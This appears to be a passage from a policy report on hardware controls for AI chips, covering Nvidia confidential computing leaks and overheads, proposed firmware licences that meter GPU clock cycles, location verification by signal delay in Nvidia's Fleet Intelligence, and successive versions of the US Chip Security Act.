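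In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the contents of each command, and the GSP encrypts its reply. The surrounding information stays readable in shared memory, including the addresses of the message queues, the length of each message, and the two pointers that mark which message comes next. An attacker on the host can find all of this by searching memory for the start of the address table, which is the only entry that contains its own address.

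From there, the attacker can watch when commands arrive and guess the type of the longer ones. The attacker might also make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity and recommend that Nvidia also encrypt the surrounding information.

The researchers also found smaller leaks elsewhere. Larger transfers between the driver and the GSP take measurably longer, so an observer can estimate their size. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so an attacker could forge its signal that it has finished erasing memory. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team before publication. None of the weaknesses they found let an attacker run unsigned firmware or forge an attestation report.

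The results are encouraging for cloud customers but less informative about use limits, because confidential mode assumes that the customer can trust the driver. The driver sits inside the protected virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GSP, and derives from it the 44 keys that protect traffic to and from the GPU. An owner trying to escape a limit would run that virtual machine and so have the keys. Encryption would not stop such an owner from sending GSP-RM a badly formed command, so the only defense would be the quality of GSP-RM's code.

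Physical attacks are another gap. Researchers have published some against the main processors that confidential GPUs depend on, and Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, excludes sophisticated ones.

### What confidential mode costs in speed

A rule that required confidential mode would be easier to accept if the mode slowed work only a little. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran the same work with the protection on and off, using the same machine and disks. They assumed that the protection works and did not test it.

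| Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Running a language model on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running one on four GPUs, with long answers | About 1.5% |
| Running one on eight GPUs, with long answers | About 3% |
| Running one on one GPU, with unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The calculations run at nearly the same speed. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU occurs because each instruction from the host has to cross an encrypted channel. Submitting one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without the protection and 15.7 with it.

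A language model may need well over a hundred such submissions for each step of its answer. In a test program with about 181 per step, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as a single unit, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid estimate the slowdown by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds. This accounts for only about 2.2 of the 3.8 milliseconds added in the first case, so their formula gives a minimum. With eight GPUs, they measured about 31 microseconds per submission.

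Unmodified software also slows down because it normally fetches each new word from the GPU while the GPU is already working on the next one, and in confidential mode it has to wait. The adapted software moves that wait to a separate worker program, which removes nearly all of the slowdown.

In training, however, no software change removed the slowdown. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results over NVLink, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic. Encryption reduced the connection's speed by 10% to 18%, depending on the method of transfer. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted on Hopper to preserve performance, so an attacker who could tap the connections between GPUs could read the data.

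The most expensive case is thus the one that governments worry about most. A 10% loss on a $100 million training run is roughly $10 million worth of computing. Developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs in many servers, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the loss at that scale is unknown.

Requiring only attestation might add much less computing time. Asad and Grunseid didn't time it, but the GPU produces a report only when somebody asks for one, not at every step of the calculation. Even hourly checks would probably take up very little of a training run that lasts weeks.

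## A design for licensing chips by firmware update

A GPU that fails an attestation check can keep computing, but offline licensing would stop it. Under this scheme, a chip works only while it has an allowance from a licence, a small file that a regulator has signed. The chip checks the file itself without a network connection, so the regulator could disable a chip by no longer issuing licences for it. In 2024, Petrie published the most detailed public plan for doing this with firmware, and thought chip makers might be using it within a year.

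### The CNAS and RAND proposals

The idea comes from two reports published in January 2024. CNAS proposed "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, much like commercial software licences. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would block the chip if its licence or firmware was out of date. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could build this in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, they could put an early version into firmware as an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling.

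The other report came from RAND, an American research organisation. Its lead author, Gabriel Kulp, later co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the scheme. RAND's design combines a licence that sets an allowance, a meter that counts use, and a "throttling action" that follows when the allowance runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. An unlicensed chip might stop altogether, or keep calculating with less access to memory.

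Intel already sells similar licences. According to O'Gara and colleagues, its On Demand scheme requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain functions of a chip.

### What the chip does with a licence

Petrie tried to design the simplest version that would work. The licence is a file with three fields: the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and a number of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. The regulator signs the whole file with its private key.

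Every AI chip can count its clock cycles, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. The firmware could therefore meter use without keeping track of the date or detecting the type of work. For this reason, Petrie expected the programming to be easier than it was for the mining limiter. His rough guess was three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but Nvidia doesn't publish the chip details that the work would depend on.

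After secure boot, the chip would go through these steps:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for one and refuses to calculate.

2. It checks the licence in four ways. The identity number must match the chip's own. The serial number must be larger than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance must be reasonable, which rules out a negative number, for example. The signature must be valid for the contents of the file and match the regulator's public key.

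3. It records the serial number as used.

4. It adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.

5. It subtracts from the meter as the clock ticks. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

Suppose chip 7041 has used licences up to number 12, and its owner loads number 13. The checks succeed, and the chip runs until the allowance is used up. If the owner loads the same file again, the chip rejects it because each new licence must have a higher serial number than the last. Changing the serial number to 14 makes the signature invalid. Chip 7042 rejects a copy of the file because the identity number in it belongs to chip 7041.

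The chip has to record the licence (step 3) before it begins work (step 4). Otherwise, its owner could cut the power just before the record was made and use the licence again.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner can't replace it without invalidating Nvidia's signature, but Nvidia can replace it by signing a new version. The regulator therefore decides who gets a licence only as long as Nvidia cooperates or the law compels it to. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from chip makers because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest. Chip makers could still distribute the finished licences from their own servers.

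Counting cycles doesn't show what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a regulator could make each new licence depend on evidence of how the owner used the last one. Separate verification software would have to supply the evidence, and needing a new licence would give the owner a reason to hand it over.

### How long each licence lasts

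Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At about 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use it up in just under a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

How long a licence lasts depends on the clock speed. In its product brief for the H100 PCIe card, NVIDIA (2022) gives a base clock of 1,125 MHz and a maximum of 1,755 MHz. The same licence would last 10.3 days at the lower speed and 6.6 days at the higher. An idle GPU would also use up its licence, because its clock keeps running.

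Weekly licences would be practical if the chip had unlimited room to record them. Ordinary flash memory has plenty of room, but an owner can copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards, which erases the record of that licence. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

Petrie prefers to record licences in spare fuses, which nobody can reset. If each licence uses one fuse, the number of fuses determines how long each licence must last. The table assumes five years of continuous use at 1.7 GHz.

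| Spare fuses | Days per licence | Cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 114 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 64 | 28.5 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 256 | 7.1 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |

All three rows fall within Petrie's guess of tens or hundreds of spare fuses. At the low end, the scheme would be nearly useless in an emergency, because a chip that had just loaded a licence could run for almost four more months. With 64 fuses, it could run for four weeks.

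Restarts make the shortage worse. The chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off, so every restart requires a new licence and uses up another fuse. A chip with 64 spare fuses whose owner restarted it every two weeks would run out in about two and a half years and be unable to record another licence.

Petrie also describes a version that needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing new random data, and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that request, so old replies can't be reused. But the chip can't start work until its owner has exchanged messages with the regulator. In a data centre with no outside connection, somebody would have to carry the messages in and out.

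### Which of the required features the H100 has

Petrie's case that the H100 could run this scheme rests on one passage in Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the card. According to the passage, a separate security chip on the board, the CEC, checks the card's stored firmware and provides rollback protection. Petrie reasoned that rollback protection requires secure permanent memory to hold the minimum version number, and concluded that the H100 has all the features the design requires.

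Other documents support some of this more directly. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and confirms that the GPU has a fused identity key. The evidence for the other features is weaker.

| Feature | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | Nertney for the H100, and the Linux kernel documentation for Hopper and Blackwell | Documented |
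| Rollback protection | The H100 NVL brief | Documented for firmware stored on the card |
| Protected storage | Rollback protection needs some | Petrie's inference, with the free space unknown |
| Device identity | Nertney and Gu and colleagues | Documented |
| Meter | Ansari on the H100's performance counters | Counters exist, but Nvidia built them for debugging |
| Halting action | The chip won't start with unsigned firmware | Stopping at the end of an allowance is Petrie's proposal |

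The rollback protection may not cover GSP-RM, the natural place for a licence check. The brief describes firmware stored on the card, whereas the host supplies GSP-RM at each start. Nvidia would need to enforce a minimum version for GSP-RM as well, or put the check in firmware that stays on the card.

According to the brief for the H100 PCIe card, the hardware halves the clock speed when the GPU is two degrees above its maximum operating temperature and shuts the GPU down at five degrees above. A licensing scheme would need a similar response when the metered allowance runs out. Temperature is the only trigger listed in the brief, so it is a guess that firmware could use the same circuits to enforce a licence.

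A regulator would have to check older chips card by card, because Nvidia offered versions of the A100 and five other Ampere products without the CEC chip when it was in short supply. Nvidia's customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, says these cards kept secure boot and rollback protection, which the GPU itself provides, but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. A regulator could ask the owner of such a card to install licensing firmware, but couldn't use attestation to confirm that the owner had done so.

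### Ways around the scheme

A critic writing as struct (2024) compared the CNAS and RAND proposals to digital rights management, which publishers use to stop people copying films and games. In both cases, the person with a reason to break the protection has physical possession of the product. But one unprotected copy of a film can supply everybody, whereas nobody can copy a GPU. Petrie is therefore most concerned about attacks that owners could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

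Loading old firmware is the easiest of these. Petrie proposes raising the chip's minimum firmware version when the owner installs the licensing firmware, and confirming the new minimum by attestation. That works only if Nvidia never signs a newer version without the licence check. Because each signature is valid for every chip of a model, unrestricted firmware for American customers would run on exported chips too. Nvidia could avoid this by putting every chip of the model under licence, with generous allowances for trusted owners. One careless release could still undo the scheme, as driver 470.05 undid the mining limiter.

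An owner might also interfere with the signals the meter counts. Petrie suggests taking several readings and comparing them. A mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, or the owner could keep trying. But an honest owner whose readings disagreed because of a fault would face the same penalty. The chip also has to check its meter against its allowance often, at moments the owner can't avoid. GSP-RM doesn't inspect each calculation, so it would probably have to enforce the limit through the clock or the power supply.

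A thief with the regulator's private key could write licences for any chip. Petrie would guard against this by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. However, requiring more signatures would let more organisations delay a lawful licence. Nvidia could replace a stolen regulator's key through a firmware update, but owners using the thief's licences would have little reason to install it. None of these measures would stop a thief who had Nvidia's own key and could sign firmware that lacks the licence check.

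Owners could save licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them, because a licence that counts cycles has no expiry date. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones. Nvidia would probably have to add this information to the report. Petrie also wants chips to hold several licences at once so that work isn't interrupted, but this would let owners keep some in reserve. A chip with 64 spare fuses that had just loaded one licence and had three more in reserve could run for another 114 days without a new one.

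Physical attacks are the hardest to rule out. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage disturbance during the signature check as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Petrie admits that the firmware design is open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible, but Petrie doesn't test it or estimate the cost, and O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the equipment is getting cheaper.

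The number of chips an attacker must unlock may protect the scheme better than the strength of each lock. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 H100s. If an attack took a technician one working day per chip, unlocking that many would take about 400 years of labour, while a smuggler with 500 chips would need about two.

A bug in the licensing firmware would remove this protection, because one program could exploit it on every chip. Petrie therefore recommends that outside researchers attack the system before anyone relies on it, and that chip makers pay people who find flaws.

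### Chips already in customers' hands

The main attraction of a firmware scheme is that it could reach chips Nvidia has already sold. Relying on new hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add security hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

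An update can arrive sooner, but the owner has to install it. Petrie suggests that governments compel installation by law where they can. Where they can't, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that runs export controls, could make installation a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases. Nvidia could also make it a condition of the warranty.

These measures would work on a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. A smuggler has no warranty to lose and no lawful way to buy more chips, so the update would mostly reach owners who were already obeying the rules. It would still have some value on their chips, because once an owner has installed the firmware and raised the minimum version, anyone who later steals or illegally buys the chip gets a locked one.

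The scheme is strongest on chips that leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and older versions blocked. Nvidia dealt with the mining limiter's faulty driver in much the same way, by changing the cards it had not yet sold.

Nvidia would have to agree to any of this. Petrie thinks it might agree in return for permission to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. CNAS similarly recommended that the government promise chip firms future access to export markets if they add specified security features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, develops the idea into a general policy, under which the Bureau would state which conditions would trigger or lift a restriction. Petrie and Aarne mention that the design could depend less on Nvidia if other companies, which make some of the components that accompany an AI chip, built a check into their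 own firmware. But an owner may find it easier to replace a separate component than to alter the GPU.

### What a wrongful shutdown would cost

O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts can disrupt a large cluster even if they are rare on each chip. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are training one model, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of halting by mistake on any given day. On average, one GPU would halt each day, and about 37% of days would pass without a halt. A GPU that stops can hold up the others until the operator replaces it or restarts the work without it.

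In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a power cut would erase every chip's remaining allowance, and restarting them all would use up 100,000 licences and as many fuses. If the owner had enough licences in reserve, work could resume straight away. Otherwise the GPUs would sit idle until the regulator issued more. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each idle day would cost $4.8 million.

The regulator could also make a mistake, such as entering the wrong identity numbers, or its own systems could fail. Longer licences give everyone more time to fix these problems, but they also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

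Petrie's design halts an unlicensed chip completely. RAND's partial throttling would only reduce the chip's capacity, which would make errors less harmful. A hospital without a licence could keep its AI system running while it sorted out the paperwork. A smuggler would also keep a working but slower chip, which might be acceptable if the aim was only to make smuggling less profitable.

### Thousands of licence checks in hardware

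Petrie's 2025 off-switches spread the licence check across up to 10,000 circuits, called security blocks, whereas the firmware scheme relies on a single check. Each block generates a random 128-bit number. The owner sends the numbers to the regulator and gets back a signed licence for each. A block that receives a valid licence keeps doing a small but essential job, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address. If an attacker disables a block without restoring its job, the calculation comes out wrong.

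| | Firmware design, 2024 | Hardware design, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | Could be included if their owners install the update | Excluded |
| Checks to defeat | One | Most of up to 10,000 |
| Regulator's public key | In the firmware, where Nvidia can replace it | Fixed in the circuits |
| After a restart | Can use a licence from its reserve | Needs new licences from the regulator |

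Petrie estimates that the design would use less than 1% of an H100, and the arithmetic holds if this means 1% of its transistors. The circuit that checks a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The blocks' share of the chip's area could differ from their share of its transistors, because some circuits pack transistors more tightly than others. The blocks would exceed 1% of the area only if their transistors took up more than twice the average space. Petrie gives no measured layout and accepts that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical design.

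Petrie's estimate that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences also looks too low. Ten thousand 128-bit numbers take up 160 kilobytes, so the estimate fits a design with fewer than 1,000 blocks. At 160 kilobytes each, 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes per round. Because random numbers look just like encrypted data, a developer might reasonably fear that somebody could hide parts of a secret AI model among them. Petrie recognises this concern, especially for data centres that are cut off from the internet.

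Fixing the public key in the circuits prevents anyone from tampering with it, but also means it can't be replaced. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching private key, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the private key in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft doesn't unlock them all. Some blocks could also use other kinds of cryptography, or none, in case somebody finds a way to break the main one.

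Petrie designed the 2025 hardware blocks to withstand a secret $1 billion project to unlock more than 10,000 chips, but doesn't claim the same for the firmware scheme. Petrie's plan was to introduce firmware licences first and move to hardware later, using the same licence files and approval process. The 2025 blocks don't quite fit that plan, because each block needs a licence for its own random number rather than one file for the whole chip.

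### Prototypes and official responses

Petrie gave a one-year timetable, but no working system is known. In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. The rating covers Petrie's hardware blocks and the idea of adapting the H100's existing counters.

The closest thing to a demonstration came in November 2023, before Petrie's proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article that CNAS (2024) excerpted. Their system locked one piece of software, whereas a GPU licence would have to lock the hardware against any software its owner might run.

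The American government has shown interest in technical controls but has not adopted this one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip export rules in October 2023, it asked for proposals on mechanisms that could support them. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, possibly including location checks.

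The bill does not require chips to be disabled. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Petrie's licence halts a chip when its allowance runs out, so it would almost certainly count as such a mechanism. The clause wouldn't forbid Nvidia from offering such a licence voluntarily.

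## Nvidia's location reporting and the dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has begun to make some customers report where their chips are, though it has not adopted a licence that halts a chip. On 30 November 2026 it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre GPUs. The software can't switch a GPU off, but much of the argument around it concerns kill switches, which would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely.

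### From optional service to requirement

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as an optional service that data-centre operators could install to find GPUs that were overheating, using too much power or producing errors. Nvidia did not mention smuggling or export controls in the announcement, and it denied that its GPUs had any "hardware tracking technology".

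Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software was generally available by May 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States.

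Nvidia now says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for companies that decline.

The pressure to comply is mostly commercial. Earlier in November the Bureau had issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

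Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it doesn't publish the total number in use. In October 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper GPUs and shipped about 6 million Blackwells, counting each Blackwell package as two GPUs. That makes about 7 million packages, of which 100,000 is roughly 1.4%. The real share is probably lower, because although some older GPUs have since gone out of service, Nvidia has sold many more. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, alone runs "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs.

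The new requirement will raise that share, but only among companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia openly. In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But by 3 December 2026 he had told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

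In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, the written testimony for that hearing, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but conceded that no company could stop it alone. He also wrote that he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company now under American investigation, was diverting chips to China. A seller's belief about a customer is weak protection, whatever the investigation finds, and location data would at least give Nvidia evidence to check that belief against.

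### What the software reports

Customers install a small program, called the agent, on each host computer. It collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the computer's settings.

The service also checks each supported GPU's integrity once a day, or whenever the customer asks. The agent passes the GPU's attestation report to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can download it in a report.

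Open source code reassures customers, but it also makes the agent easy to alter. The agent is ordinary software on a computer the owner controls, and the GPU doesn't check its signature, so the owner could edit it to send false temperatures or omit a GPU from the list. The owner can't forge the attestation report in the same way, because the GPU signs it.

It is less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia says that in the general release, customers see their GPUs in "compute zones", groups of computers enrolled in the same place. This grouping seems to rely on customers to report the location truthfully. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that Fleet Intelligence combines the agent's readings with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is. Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain the method, but the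 general technique is simple.

### Turning a delay into a distance

A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance that light covers in that time. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms):

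200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the possible distance. This distance is an upper limit, because cables rarely run straight and every device along the way adds delay. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than the signal speed allows.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 10 ms. A cautious inspector would calculate the maximum distance using the higher speed of radio signals through air, nearly 300,000 km per second, because the chip's owner could reply over a chain of radio links. The chip could then be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, at nearly 2,000 km.

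A slow reply proves much less than a quick one, because the chip might be in China or the network might be busy. The server can repeat the test and keep only the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is near the server. If every reply is slow, somebody has to investigate.

Precision depends on having a server close to the chip. According to Voltgrid News, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light in fibre travels that distance and back in about 0.32 ms. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in.

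Most export rules require knowing only a chip's country, but near a border that takes a more precise measurement. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 ms to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. Timing replies could not show which of two neighbouring data centres held the chip.

Measuring delay also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. The American government is addressing this through separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

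### Why the chip has to sign its reply

The timing of a reply doesn't show where a chip is if another machine can reply in its place. Suppose a company moves its GPUs from Singapore to Shenzhen and leaves a cheap computer behind. If the server accepts an unsigned reply, that computer can respond within a millisecond, and the GPUs will appear to still be in Singapore.

The server can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and accepting a reply only if the GPU has signed that number with its own key. The computer in Singapore doesn't have the key. It could forward the request to Shenzhen, but the signal would travel about 2,600 km each way, so the reply would take at least 26 ms. Because the number is new, the company can't reuse an old reply. The server must also check which GPU signed, or a single GPU left in Singapore could answer for the others.

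Signing takes time, which loosens the limit on how far away the GPU could be. If signing takes 5 ms, a GPU in the next room could appear to be up to 500 km away. The server could subtract 5 ms from each measurement, but then an owner who sped up the signing could make a distant GPU look closer. Fast, predictable signing would therefore matter as much as a fast network.

An owner who extracted a GPU's key could put it in the cheap computer and defeat the test. Extracting the key would take a difficult physical attack, but Voltgrid News cites a warning from the technology site Tech Times that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

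Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. For a Hopper GPU such as the H100, it therefore has to rely on what software on the host reports. An owner could keep reporting that a missing H100 was present and working, and the service would have no signed evidence to contradict this.

Nvidia gives no reason for leaving Hopper out, and the hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Hopper GPUs already produce attestation reports for confidential computing, and the CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes of location verification exist on H100s. Until Nvidia adds support, regulators will have to check these older GPUs mainly by visiting them. Nvidia says it will continue its own visits to customers' sites.

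### The Chip Security Act, version by version

Fleet Intelligence is a company policy that Nvidia could change or drop. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking a legal condition of export. The bill has changed considerably since lawmakers first discussed it, so descriptions of one version are often wrong about another.

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters that he planned a bill that would have regulators track exported chips and would stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. The second provision would have come close to requiring a kill switch.

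Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House version of the Act on 15 May 2025. *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) left out the start-up block but directed the Department of Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the bill, took this to include deliberate slowdowns and kill switches.

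By July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed audits and company certifications as alternatives to location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the wtfvote.us tracking page *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then drafted another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (28 June 2026), to attach to a larger bill. The table compares it with the original.

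| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the exporter must provide | Location verification on the chip | Audits, company attestations, location checks by signal delay, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
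| Study of checking workloads and altering smuggled chips | Required | Left out |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require them |
| New hardware for location checks | Not mentioned | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require it |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the rules under certain conditions |

The choice of methods is the largest change. The attestations in the June text are statements by a trusted company that it can account for its chips, not signed reports from a GPU. Commerce could carry out the June text using only inspections and these statements, without ever requiring a chip to respond to a server.

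Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the committee's March version only requires inspections to be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips back before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism also applies to the June text, which uses the same word.

The June text is also weaker than the March version on reporting. In the March passage that Rehman quotes, Commerce's final rule had to include a duty to report failed checks, but under the June text it only "may include" one.

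Both the 2025 bill and the June text would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, neither of which an attestation report shows. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory.

The Act would not create a duty to install kill switches, but it also would not clearly forbid the government from seeking them by another route, because a separate clause preserves the government's other powers under existing export law. Under the clause on hardware, any compulsory location check would have to work through software or firmware, or with hardware that the chip already has.

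Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026. In July, Senator Banks' office reprinted a news report that the Senate was expected to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports to China (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on it in November, according to Rehman. On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

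### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters argue that the Act would make smuggling harder with few drawbacks. In a statement on Capitol Releases, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said that the Act would protect American industry and make American technology harder to steal. According to the 2025 bill, allies could also benefit, because the government might allow larger and faster shipments of chips it could track.

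The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology trade associations asked in a letter for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the rules took effect. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it. It also pointed out that Nvidia had described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

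Foster says that Nvidia went further in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's representatives had helped him with technical questions, and he says they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

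Foster is a cosponsor of the Act, so he has a reason to present Nvidia's remarks favourably. But his account fits Nvidia's earlier statement, and less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia announced that it would require location verification from neoclouds. Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that the idea can't work at all.

The association's word "untested" is easier to defend. Running a system on 100,000 GPUs doesn't establish how well it detects cheating when most of those GPUs belong to customers who volunteered. In a useful test, outsiders would secretly move some GPUs and try to hide it. The results would show how many moved GPUs still passed and how many unmoved ones failed. Nvidia has published no such results. The June text would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, but only in a later study due two years after the Act became law.

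The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has a different objection, that the mechanisms could create new security weaknesses. The risk depends on what the mechanism can do. An attacker who broke into a location service could learn where the world's AI chips are, which would be useful to a spy or a thief, while one who took over a kill switch could stop the chips. The June text also rules out reading the Act as requiring anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

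### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, one of the company's chips for China. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had such functions.

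Nvidia answered at length in an August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company stated that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps after selling the car. It did not object to monitoring software that customers install with their knowledge and consent.

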